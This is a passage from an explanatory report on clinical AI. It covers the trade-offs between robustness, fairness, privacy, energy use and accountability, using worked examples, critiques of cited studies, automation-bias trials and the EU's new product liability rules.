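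| Ill patients with a faint shadow (3 mm) | 10 | 50 |
| Sensitivity with a threshold of 2.5 mm | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity with a threshold of 4 mm | 90% | 50% |

Ordinary training can set the threshold at 2.5 mm, which classifies everyone correctly. But an attacker could make a harmless mark look 3 mm wide or a faint shadow look 2 mm wide, and no threshold prevents both errors. Adversarial training therefore protects the 200 healthy patients rather than the 60 with faint shadows, by setting a threshold such as 4 mm. The model then misses half of the ill patients in group B, even without an attack.

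Each group has equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. The gap arises because the disease more often looks faint in group B, so adding equal numbers of patients to both groups would not close it. A lower limit on the attack would help, because the 2.5 mm threshold would still classify everyone correctly if the attacker could change widths by only 0.4 mm. The developer should therefore base the limit on a realistic threat and report each group's sensitivity without an attack as well as with one.

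### The Parkinson's study

Muhammad and colleagues studied robustness and fairness together, using data from about 1,080 people with and without Parkinson's disease. They trained a decision tree and a random forest (a collection of many decision trees), adjusting the data beforehand to reduce bias. In the decision tree, the adjustment cut the racial gap in selection rates from 45 percentage points to less than 1, but accuracy fell from 82% to 75% and the gap between men and women grew from 3 points to 18.

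The researchers then simulated two attacks. They reversed 5% of the training labels for the decision tree, and for the random forest they added a column of data that matched a sensitive characteristic, such as race, 90% of the time. They report that accuracy fell by about 10 points for the decision tree and more than 20 for the random forest, and conclude that attacks make predictions less fair.

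The data do not support that conclusion. According to their captions, the two attack tables compare results with and without the fairness adjustment, but the text describes the same columns as results before and after an attack. In the poisoning table, the racial gap in selection rates shrinks from 46 points to 10.5, yet the text calls this a loss of fairness.

Other figures contradict each other. One table lists an accuracy of 82% for the decision tree, but also shows that it correctly identified only 5% of ill people and 3% of healthy ones, which would make its accuracy about 4%. The second attack's effect is also suspiciously large. Accuracy by race fell from 88.5% to 60.5%, even though the added column was present in both training and testing and should have made little difference to a random forest.

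Because each attack was reported in detail for a different model, the results cannot show which model is more robust. The study also did not test a defence against either attack. It trained a small neural network with "adversarial debiasing", which stops a second model from guessing a patient's group. The table presents this as robustness, but it is a fairness method. It reduced the racial gap in selection rates from 9.4 to 3.5 points and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. This is the study's most plausible evidence on fairness, but it is not evidence of robustness to attacks.

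### Why robust training can reveal more about patients

Robustness to distribution shift usually goes together with privacy. A model that has learned general signs of disease performs about as well on new patients as on its training patients, which leaves little difference for a membership inference attack to exploit.

Adversarial training can instead make membership inference easier. It trains the model to give the right answer for each training patient and for every slightly altered version of that patient's data. A large model can achieve this by fitting its training patients very closely, without becoming equally reliable on new ones. This increases the difference in the model's confidence between the two groups, which membership inference uses to identify training patients. An attacker can also look for people whose results stay the same when the input changes slightly, since this suggests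 they were in the training data.

Clipping and noise, the tools of differential privacy, sometimes make a model more robust. Clipping reduces the damage from a few poisoned or mislabelled records, and noise makes it harder for the model to depend on details that only a few records share. But the formal guarantee weakens quickly as poisoned records are added, because ε is multiplied by their number, just as it is multiplied by the number of X-rays when a patient has several. At ε = 1, five poisoned records can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148, ignoring δ.

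Neither tool can distinguish a wrong record from an unusual one, so making a model steadier this way may harm small groups. The tools also do not protect against a new scanner or an altered image after training.

### Monitoring uses the data that privacy rules restrict

A hospital can watch for some kinds of drift without sensitive data. Each week, it can track missing test results, average risk scores and alerts per ward. A sudden change may reveal a broken data feed, but it could also reflect a flu outbreak that the model is handling well. To find out whether the model has become less accurate, the hospital has to link the model's predictions to what happened to the patients.

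Those outcomes can mislead because clinicians act on the alerts. If a nurse responds to a warning and prevents a patient from deteriorating, the correct alert looks like a false alarm, and a model retrained on such data may learn that similar patients are safe. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the sepsis study, they could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They note that this problem has no standard solution.

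Monitoring fairness also requires knowing each patient's group and having enough cases in each group. If sensitivity in group B fell from 80% to 70%, a hospital would need about 140 patients from group B who deteriorate to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a conventional statistical test. With 100 such patients a year, reaching that number would take almost a year and a half.

The hospital therefore has a reason to keep predictions, outcomes and ethnicity together for a long time, while privacy is a reason to delete them early. It could keep only running totals of flagged and missed patients in each group. These totals are much less sensitive if the groups are large enough, but the hospital cannot use them to correct a faulty definition of the outcome later, or to examine a subgroup it had not counted separately, such as older Black women.

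If monitoring reveals a problem, an update may fix it, but the earlier checks then have to be repeated. The old alert threshold may no longer give the same sensitivity, and an update that helps most patients can harm a small group. Privacy losses also add up. Under the simplest calculation, a patient whose record is used to train five versions, each with ε = 2, has a total ε of 10. Regulators also have rules on updates to approved devices.

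Frequent updates make it especially hard to check a model's performance for small groups. If a hospital installs a new version every year and sees 100 deteriorating patients from group B in that time, it will replace each version before it has the 140 cases it needs. Adding counts from other hospitals helps only if they use the same version. If each hospital has adjusted the model to its own records, the combined figures describe several different models.

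## What does sustainability ask for, and what does it cost the other requirements?

Every update to a model uses energy for retraining and repeating the tests. Sustainability means measuring that energy, along with the associated carbon emissions and hardware, and using no more than good care requires. These amounts are small for most clinical software, but privacy and fairness measures can multiply them, and language models use far more energy per patient than older tools.

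### How to calculate a footprint

The basic calculation has two steps:

energy = power × time × overhead

carbon = energy × grid intensity

Power is what the processors and memory draw. Free software can log it, whereas using the manufacturer's rated power can overstate the energy by a factor of up to 4.1, according to *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026). Overhead is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so a value of 1.2 means that cooling and other services add 20%. Grid intensity is the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh), which *Tug of Watts* (Sudhi, Billi and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 328 g for Germany in 2025. If a hospital buys renewable electricity, *From precision to planetary health* suggests reporting carbon twice, once based on the local grid and once based on the contract.

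Suppose a German hospital adapts an existing language model to its own notes (fine-tuning), then uses it to write 500 short summaries a day. *Medical LLMs* estimates that fine-tuning took between 0.46 and 0.64 kWh for each of five models, so the example assumes 0.5 kWh, equivalent to a processor drawing 250 watts for two hours. The figures for daily use come from *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication*, where a small language model used 0.168 watt-hours (Wh) per reply and a simple classifier that picks a prewritten answer used 0.00223 Wh per question. The overhead factor is 1.2.

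| Invented example | One fine-tuning run | A year of summaries | A year of classifier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 182,500 | 182,500 |
| Energy at the computer | 0.5 kWh | 30.7 kWh | 0.41 kWh |
| Energy with overhead | 0.6 kWh | 36.8 kWh | 0.49 kWh |
| Carbon | 0.2 kg | 12.1 kg | 0.16 kg |

After about 3,000 replies, or six days, the summaries have used more energy in total than the fine-tuning run. The classifier takes more than a year to reach that point. Real summaries would probably use more energy than the table shows, because the measured replies were small talk with patients and a chart takes longer to process.

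The table also leaves out the original training of the language model. *Where Should Agents Live?* cites research on two general models for which use consumed more energy than training only after about 205 million and 593 million queries. At 500 queries a day, one hospital would need more than a thousand years to reach even the lower figure. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* reports estimates that use takes hundreds to thousands of times as much energy as training. Both can be true because the ratio depends on the size of the training run and how many hospitals share the model.

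A full account also includes hardware, water and storage. *Carbon Reporting Practices in the NHS* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that manufacturing high-end processors can roughly double the footprint, which would bring the year of summaries to about 24 kg. Estimates in *Quantifying the Relationship Between Clinical Safety and Environmental Impact in Therapeutic LLMs* (Safaei, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) imply 3.6 to 6.1 litres of water per kWh, or 130 to 225 litres for the summaries. Storage can matter more than either hardware or water. In one radiology department described in *The environmental impact of diagnostic imaging*, workstations and data storage together accounted for about 57 tonnes of carbon a year.

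### What researchers have measured

Sudhi and colleagues ran 13 open language models on standard sets of medical questions. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One pass through the questions used 0.012 to 0.089 kWh. The table shows three fine-tuned models from the same family.

| Model size | Correct answers | Energy per test run |
|---|---|---|
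| 0.6 billion parameters | 49.5% | 0.031 kWh |
| 4 billion parameters | 74.2% | 0.054 kWh |
| 14 billion parameters | 81.0% | 0.089 kWh |

Sudhi and colleagues report that the largest model is 64% more accurate than the smallest and uses 187% more energy. They call such gains marginal, but this understates them, because a model that gets half the questions wrong is unsuitable for clinical use however little energy it needs. A hospital would more realistically choose between the two larger models, where the larger one uses 65% more energy and is about 7 percentage points more accurate.

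Safaei and colleagues compared energy with safety in simulated therapy conversations, where the model had to notice risks such as suicide or domestic violence. GPT-5.5 had the highest safety score, 96.0 out of 100, at an estimated 6.44 kWh per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93.4 at 0.11 kWh, about a sixtieth of the energy. The 2.6-point difference would justify the extra energy if it included a missed suicide risk, but not if it came only from a few clumsy replies. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help, since high reasoning beat no reasoning in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

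These energy figures are estimated from a model of the hardware rather than measured with meters. Safaei and colleagues had to leave out 15 of 28 base models because too little was known about how they run.

Carbon estimates for seemingly similar tasks differ widely. The fine-tuning runs in *Medical LLMs* emitted between 0.19 and 0.28 kg of carbon each, but *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) gives 61 kg for each of its smaller models. For a single prompt to a commercial chatbot, the study of preoperative communication cites 0.24 Wh, which is about 0.08 g of carbon on the German grid. Reynolds takes a figure more than 50 times as high, 4.32 g, from a company's web page and a LinkedIn post.

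Estimates of energy use are even less certain for agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of such estimates, lists two figures for a session with a coding agent, 41 and 600 Wh. The gap comes mainly from different assumptions about the energy needed to reread earlier text, a figure that no provider discloses.

Part of the variation in energy figures reflects real differences in how the hardware is used. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests in which an agent working through tasks one after another used 63 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded server, partly because the processors sat idle while the agent ran other programs. A hospital therefore cannot apply a figure from a busy data centre to a machine on its own premises.

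### What privacy and fairness cost in energy

Private training took ten times as long as ordinary training in the Aachen X-ray study, so at the same power it would use ten times the energy. For the fine-tuning run in the example, that would mean 2 kg of carbon instead of 0.2 kg. Wasif and colleagues found in their federated learning tests that encrypted computation also adds work.

Most of that resource use occurs during training. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models to make them steadier, also uses extra energy for every patient. Five models of the same size use five times the energy of one for as long as the hospital runs them. Monitoring small groups requires storing records for years, and backups multiply the storage needed.

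Fairness methods differ in how much energy they use. In *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms*, De Martino, Voria and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of model on four datasets, with each of six fairness methods and with none. They ran each combination 30 times, for 3,360 runs in total. The table shows some of the results for one dataset, which covers the health care needs of 15,830 Americans. Energy is in joules (3,600 joules are 1 Wh).

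| Fairness method | Energy for training | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 J | 12 points |
| Reweighing | 83 J | 6 points |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 49 J | 6 points |
| Grid search | 640 J | 29 points |
| Exponentiated gradient | 4,400 J | 5 points, in the other direction |

Reweighing gives some patients more influence in training, so the program still trains only one model. Exponentiated gradient solves a series of training problems and combines the solutions, which is why it used 46 times as much energy as training without a fairness method. On this dataset it achieved little more than the two lower-energy methods. Grid search used more energy and widened the gap. The lower-energy methods did less well on other data. On German credit data, the Meta Fair Classifier left the gap unchanged, while exponentiated gradient almost closed it.

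All these amounts are tiny. The 4,400 joules are about 1.2 Wh, the energy the small language model in the example uses for seven replies. A hospital with a model this small has no environmental reason to avoid the most effective fairness method. The same ratio would matter if a developer had to retrain a large image or language model dozens of times.

### Can privacy save energy?

In *An Interdisciplinary Exploration of Trade-offs between Energy, Privacy and Accuracy*, de Reus, Dresen and colleagues (2024) found that it can. They trained three kinds of model on census records and on school records, and measured the energy used with sensors in the processor. They compared the original data with synthetic data and with k-anonymised data, in which details are deleted or blurred until each person's record looks the same as several others.

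Models trained on k-anonymised data used 24% to 80% less energy. Their accuracy hardly changed on the census records and rose from about 0.70 to more than 0.82 on the school records. Synthetic data usually made little difference to energy use, presumably because the models still had about as much data to process.

K-anonymity produces this saving by removing information. It removed 19% to 32% of the entries in the census data and 74% to 84% of those in the school data. At one setting, all three kinds of model scored exactly 0.826 on the school records, which suggests that they were giving nearly every pupil the same answer. In hospital data, k-anonymity first removes unusual details, such as a rare disease or a minority ethnic origin, so patients in small groups would probably lose the most. De Reus and colleagues did not use health data and state that their study does not cover regulated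 sectors such as healthcare.

Pagliari, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Sustainable Framework for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, did include hospital data, on the survival of 9,105 seriously ill patients. They found no clear link between privacy and emissions. But they added the privacy-protecting noise while generating synthetic data, not during training, and the synthetic datasets were as large as the originals. The result therefore provides no evidence about emissions from the slower private training used in Aachen.

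The choice of model mattered more. On the hospital data, the most accurate model was 97.7% accurate. A simple decision tree was 95.6% accurate, produced less than a quarter of the carbon emissions, and had a smaller gap between men and women. Another model eliminated that gap but was only 25.5% accurate.

### Smaller and shared models

Smaller models often improve privacy as well as sustainability. In Askari and Golnari's X-ray tests, the two changes that made membership inference harder were a simpler model and a shorter training run, both of which also reduce computing.

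*Evaluating the environmental sustainability of AI in radiology* (Thomson, Perdomo-Lampignano et al., 2025) found six studies that measured environmental effects. Models designed to be lightweight cut carbon emissions by a median factor of 7.8 compared with leading alternatives, with similar or better clinical performance. The designers of the lightweight models ran these comparisons themselves, so the figure probably overstates the reduction.

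Sharing a pretrained model saves energy because each hospital only has to adapt it. *The climate impacts of healthcare digitalization* cites an estimate of 6,912 tonnes of carbon for training GPT-4, an amount no hospital could justify for its own use. Pretraining also reduces the accuracy lost to private training, as the X-ray studies showed. Collecting less data helps both sustainability and privacy, as long as the data still include enough patients from small groups for an audit.

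Running a model inside the hospital keeps patients' questions away from outside companies, but a machine that handles one request at a time can use much more energy per answer than a busy shared server. The preoperative system reduces this problem by sending routine medical questions to its classifier, which uses about a seventy-fifth as much energy as the language model.

Hospitals can consider energy use without sacrificing accuracy. *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* tested five language models on 20 breast cancer cases, measured the carbon footprint of each and kept the two with the best combination of performance and low emissions.

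### Does compression harm small groups?

Compression makes a trained model smaller, usually by storing its numbers less precisely. This shifts every patient's score slightly, but only changes whether a patient triggers an alert if the score is near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and compression can move a score by up to 0.02. If 5 of 100 ill patients in group A and 20 of 100 in group B score between 0.50 and 0.52, compression can reduce sensitivity by up to 5 points in group A and 20 points in group B.

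*Embedded Trustworthy AI for Healthcare* (Tompea, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, tested compression together with fairness and privacy, using two diabetes datasets. The first has 768 women of Pima heritage, whom Tompea split in half at about age 29. He added random noise to the training data to imitate privacy protection, then stored each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32. He used the second dataset, which has 101,766 hospital stays, to test compression of a larger model without added noise.

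| Test | Gap in sensitivity before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Pima data, no noise | 17.7 points | 16.2 points |
| Pima data, moderate noise | 19.2 points | 24.5 points |
| Pima data, strongest noise | 22.1 points | 36.9 points |
| Hospital stays, no noise | 4.1 points | 1.6 points |

On the Pima data, compression and noise together did more harm than either alone. The hospital would also have gained nothing from compression, because the model had only 221 parameters. Compressing it made the file slightly larger and the model slower. The model for hospital stays had about 155,000 parameters, and compression made it 3.9 times smaller and 3.6 times faster.

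The improvement in the last row is weak evidence of greater fairness, because a model that misses almost everyone in both groups also has a small gap between them. Tompea's model probably flagged very few patients. It was right 88.2% of the time, both before and after compression, while a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 89% of the time, since about 11% of the stays in that dataset ended in readmission within 30 days.

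Tompea's preferred remedy has a similar weakness. Raising the alert threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 on the Pima data narrowed the average gap from 15.2 to 12.4 points and lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. But a higher threshold can only lower sensitivity, and the thesis reports the gap but not each group's sensitivity.

The noise offered weak protection, with a nominal ε of 9.7 at best, and Tompea acknowledges that it carries no formal guarantee. He measured speed and file size but not energy. Both age groups were large, so his results cannot show whether compression harms small groups. A hospital can check this fairly easily by running the original and compressed models on the same patients and counting, in each group, the correct alerts that the compressed model misses. Using the same patients for both models requires fewer cases than comparing two separate samples.

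### Is the footprint large enough to matter?

Most researchers have paid little attention to sustainability. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 673 publications on hospital AI up to the end of 2023 and checked which of the World Health Organization's six ethical principles they discussed in depth. Equity was discussed in depth most often, in 49% of publications, and "responsive and sustainable" AI, which covers more than the environment, least often, in 6%. None of the 44 studies that developed an application discussed the latter in depth, so the ten AI-PROGNOSIS developers who gave environmental well-being a score of zero were not unusual.

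*Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* estimates that a session of 50 prompts emits about 24 g of carbon and calls this negligible beside clinical activities. Reynolds's comparisons imply about 17 kg for an MRI scan and 150 g for a blood test. The year of summaries in the example emits 12 kg, which preventing a single unnecessary MRI scan would more than offset. If errors in the summaries led doctors to order 80 extra blood tests, those tests would add another 12 kg. For a small model, the effect on care matters far more than the electricity, so a more accurate model can be greener even if it uses more energy.

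However, we cannot assume that the effect on care is favourable. Thomson and colleagues found no study comparing the environmental impact of an AI-supported pathway with that of standard care.

Scale alone does not make short prompts a serious problem, although small emissions do add up when an image reader runs on every scan and a chatbot can answer questions at every appointment. Reynolds estimates that British general practitioners' use of ChatGPT emits about 349 tonnes of carbon a year, as much as 20,000 MRI scans, assuming one prompt at a fifth of all appointments and 4.32 g per prompt. With the lower figure of 0.08 g, the total would be about 6 tonnes, or fewer than 400 scans for the whole country.

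Agents could add much more to a hospital's emissions than single replies do. *TokWatt* estimates that one task delegated to a coding agent uses 150 Wh, about 900 times the energy of a reply in the example. If a hospital gave 500 tasks of that size a day to agents that read whole charts and looked up guidelines, the work would emit about 9 tonnes a year, as much as 500 MRI scans. The estimate is based on one person's use of a coding tool, so the true figure for clinical work could be much lower or higher.

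The objection therefore holds for risk scores, image readers and short replies in a single hospital, but weakens as the software does more for each patient. Hospitals will need figures from vendors to judge whether it applies to them, and vendors face little legal pressure to publish those figures. Reynolds proposes contracts that require vendors to state the energy used for training, retraining and daily use.

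## Who answers for harm when a decision was supported by AI?

A hospital and its vendor can agree by contract on who pays for which errors, but this does not settle what either owes an injured patient. That question involves three ideas that people often confuse. Responsibility means having a task to do, such as testing a model before use. Accountability means having to explain what happened and put it right. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation. The three can fall on different parties. For example, a head of radiology may have to explain why a colleague missed a tumour, while the hospital's insurer pays.

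### One missed diagnosis

In an invented case, a 34-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. The doctor thinks her heart looks enlarged on the X-ray, but the hospital's AI image reader reports no abnormality. He drops the idea and sends her home with an inhaler. Five days later she is in intensive care with heart failure. The model had given her a low score because it used her age as a shortcut.

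| Invented example | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | That the model misses more enlarged hearts in younger patients | The training data, the threshold and the instructions for use |
| Hospital | How well the model works on its own younger patients | Whether to buy it, which patients to use it for and how much time doctors have |
| Doctor | The woman's symptoms and his own reading of the X-ray | The decision to send her home without an ultrasound of the heart |

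The doctor could have prevented the harm most easily, but he did not know that the model was less reliable for a woman of 34. The developer could have discovered this but never saw the patient. The hospital could have compared the model's results with what later happened to its patients, but it might need years to see enough young patients with enlarged hearts.

### The responsibility gap

Some ethicists conclude from such cases that nobody is fully responsible. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two conditions behind this argument. The decision-maker must have enough control over the decision (the control condition) and understand it and its consequences (the epistemic condition). The doctor fails the epistemic condition because he cannot see how the model reached its result. The developer and the hospital fail the control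 condition because neither decided to send the woman home. The software influenced the decision, but it cannot explain itself or make amends.

Both conditions are matters of degree, which weakens the argument. The doctor had read the X-ray himself and abandoned his reading without a further test. Doctors also prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, and they remain responsible because trials show how often the drugs fail and in whom. The doctor had no such figures for the image reader. The developer or the hospital could have supplied them, so much of the gap exists because nobody ran the tests or shared the results.

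In practice, the clinician is usually responsible because he decides whether to follow the advice. This gives the patient a clear person to turn to, but Bagave and colleagues warn that it can make the clinician a scapegoat for other people's mistakes. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, would treat the doctor and the AI as a single responsible unit and require the doctor to examine the AI's output critically. But the AI cannot answer questions or pay damages, so the burden would probably still fall on the doctor.

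Another answer is that the hospital should answer for the harm, because it chooses the software, sets the working conditions and can change both for future patients. But it often cannot inspect or retrain a model it has bought, and a small hospital may have too few patients and staff to test one.

Sharing responsibility fits the example best, since each party had something the others lacked. But each may wait for the others to act, so the parties need to divide the tasks in advance. The developer could report error rates by age, the hospital could check them locally and tell its doctors, and the doctor would remain responsible for examining the patient.

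### The joint accountability framework

Bagave and colleagues turn this idea into a framework. They define accountability as a relationship between an "actor", who must explain and justify their conduct, and a "forum", which can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences. The patient is the "principal", who entrusts their health to the actors. They group everyone from data collectors to clinicians into one set of actors, because patients do not distinguish between them.

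A hospital's authorities oversee its clinicians, and the company that develops the AI oversees its engineers, but no body oversees the whole process from development to clinical use. This makes it easier for each party to blame another.

The framework divides accountability into three tiers. At the product level, each organisation answers for what it makes: the data, the model or the treatment plan. At the process level, it uses logs, written procedures and audits to account for how it worked. At the decision level, the healthcare professionals and the AI team are jointly accountable. Bagave and colleagues argue that even advice a doctor may ignore affects the doctor's decision, since using it takes training, thought and time. They recommend explaining the model's output to help healthcare professionals and the AI team share information.

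The framework would require the developer in the example to help explain the woman's case, in addition to answering for the quality of its model. But the decision tier does not clearly include the hospital's managers, who chose where to use the software. Bagave and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has no empirical grounding and leave open how much accountability the parties could share.

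### How well do clinicians catch wrong advice?

Many people expect clinicians to catch a model's errors. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit posts from medical communities. Human oversight was the most common concern, at 31.6% of posts, compared with 1.7% for personally identifiable information. Experiments have tested whether oversight works, particularly whether clinicians show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong.

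*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

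In one trial, doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from missing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

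In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before and after AI advice. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions alone. For each question, they then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

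In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and convincing sources were not assigned at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, clinicians seem least likely to catch a wrong answer when it looks well supported.

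Two studies of pathologists' work give very different error rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI.

| Study | Decisions made with AI | Correct without AI, wrong with it |
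|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 736 | 23 (3.1%) |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 560 | 38 (6.8%) |
| Lung pathology trial | 5,264 | 32 (0.6%) |

The rate in the lung trial was low partly because the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 cases. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's wrong one. A hospital with a less accurate model would have more such errors even if its pathologists were just as careful. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgement, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

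*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. This counts against relying on explanations as heavily as Bagave and colleagues do. *AI Consilium* also cites trials in which doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone, which suggests that doctors also reject some good advice.

A final check by a clinician therefore prevents some harm, but it should not be a hospital's only safeguard. The doctor who dropped his correct suspicion did what many doctors do in experiments, and both the developer and the hospital could have planned for that.

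### What makes a decision traceable

To find out why the woman went home, an investigator needs to reconstruct what happened. That takes four kinds of record:

- A version record shows which model, threshold and settings were in use that day.
- An input and output log contains the X-ray as the model received it, the score, the message on the screen and the time it appeared.
- An override record shows whether the doctor followed the advice, and why.
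- An incident report connects the woman's heart failure to her first visit.

Without the version record, the developer might test a newer model, find that it reads the X-ray correctly and conclude that nothing was wrong. Without a timestamp, nobody could tell whether the doctor saw the message before he decided. The usual override record would help little because the doctor agreed with the software. To know what the doctor first suspected, the hospital would need to record his opinion before showing him the model's, as Chanda and colleagues did. This takes extra time, so it may be practical only for a sample of patients or for high-risk decisions.

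Harm can easily go unreported when software fails silently. For example, an intensive care team treating a patient with heart failure may not know that an AI image reader was involved in the patient's care. *Toward a responsible future* (2024), which draws on meetings of more than 200 clinicians, developers, lawyers, patients and others in the United States, found no established method for reporting harm from AI tools. It recommends national safety monitoring and reporting.

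A doctor who expects a court to read the override log may find it safer to agree with the software, even when there is good reason not to. The hospital can reduce this pressure by reviewing wrongly accepted advice as carefully as wrongly rejected advice.

### Keeping logs without exposing patients

A useful log contains patients' symptoms, test results and diagnoses, along with details of how individual doctors work. The GDPR lets organisations keep identifiable data only for as long as their purpose requires, but sets no fixed number of years. Keeping evidence for a legal claim is a legitimate purpose, but a hospital would struggle to justify keeping a full second copy of every patient's data indefinitely in case someone sues.

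The hospital can store less data and still be able to trace a decision. If the X-ray is already in the patient's record, the log needs only a reference to it and a note of how the software processed it. The hospital can replace names with codes and keep the key elsewhere. After a year or two, it could delete the detailed inputs and keep only the version, score and decision, unless someone has reported an incident. That would be long enough for the woman in the example, who fell ill within days. But if a patient learns after four years that a tumour was visible on an old scan, and the model had also used inputs that have since been deleted, the hospital could not fully reconstruct what the model was given.

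An outside auditor can sometimes check a model without seeing the records, by sending the hospital a program that counts missed cases by age group and returns only the totals. Bagave and colleagues mention the term "opaque transparency" for sharing insights without full disclosure. From the totals, the auditor could learn that the model misses too many young patients, but not why one particular woman went home. The auditor also has to trust the hospital to run the program on the complete log, and a minimum group size, meant to protect privacy, could hide the group at risk.

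An auditor can also run separate test X-rays through the model. This exposes none of the hospital's records and could reveal the age gap, but it does not test the hospital's scanner or how its doctors respond to the results.

Alternatively, the auditor can read a random sample of coded records. This shows how individual decisions were made, but rare faults are easy to miss. If a fault affects 1 in 500 records, a sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing no affected records.

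The hospital can detect tampering by calculating a short code from each day's log and depositing it with an outside body. Any later change to the log would produce a different code. Blockchains, which Bagave and colleagues list among the proposed accountability tools, work in a similar way. These methods can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was accurate.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

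The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products even if the manufacturer was not at fault. According to a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products that reach the market or enter use after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products, so an image reader sold in 2024 would fall under the old rules unless a later update changed it substantially.

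Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. According to its preamble, AI providers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its makers supply it non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. A hospital can become a manufacturer if it develops a model for its own use, or if, without the manufacturer's consent, it substantially modifies a model it bought and puts it into service.

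A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody can expect an image reader to find every enlarged heart, so one miss does not prove a defect. A large, undisclosed gap in performance between younger and older patients would be stronger evidence. A warning in the leaflet cannot make a defective product safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, which includes users' predictable lapses of concentration. The experiments on automation bias could help the woman argue that over-reliance is just as predictable.

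The doctor's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. A contract between the hospital and the developer cannot limit her claim either, although it may affect how they divide the cost.

The woman must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. First, if her evidence makes her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the hospital holds the logs and she has sued only the developer, the directive does not help her get them, and she must rely on national law or her right to a copy of her own data.

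Second, the court must presume that the product is defective if:

- the developer does not disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

The European Parliament and Council give a lack of legally required logging functions as an example of a broken safety rule. The AI Act's requirement to include these functions applies to AI in medical devices only from August 2028.

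If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the woman only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble names machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty and says she need not explain how the model works. The developer can still rebut any of these presumptions, and might argue that the doctor would have sent her home anyway. A record of the doctor's first suspicion would weaken that argument.

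The developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. That defence would be hard to use here, because comparing results by age would have revealed the problem. The developer remains liable for defects that arise later from its own updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the hospital fails to install a safety update, the developer may escape liability. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

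A patient has three years to sue after she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. These limits give developers and hospitals a reason to keep evidence much longer than routine monitoring requires.

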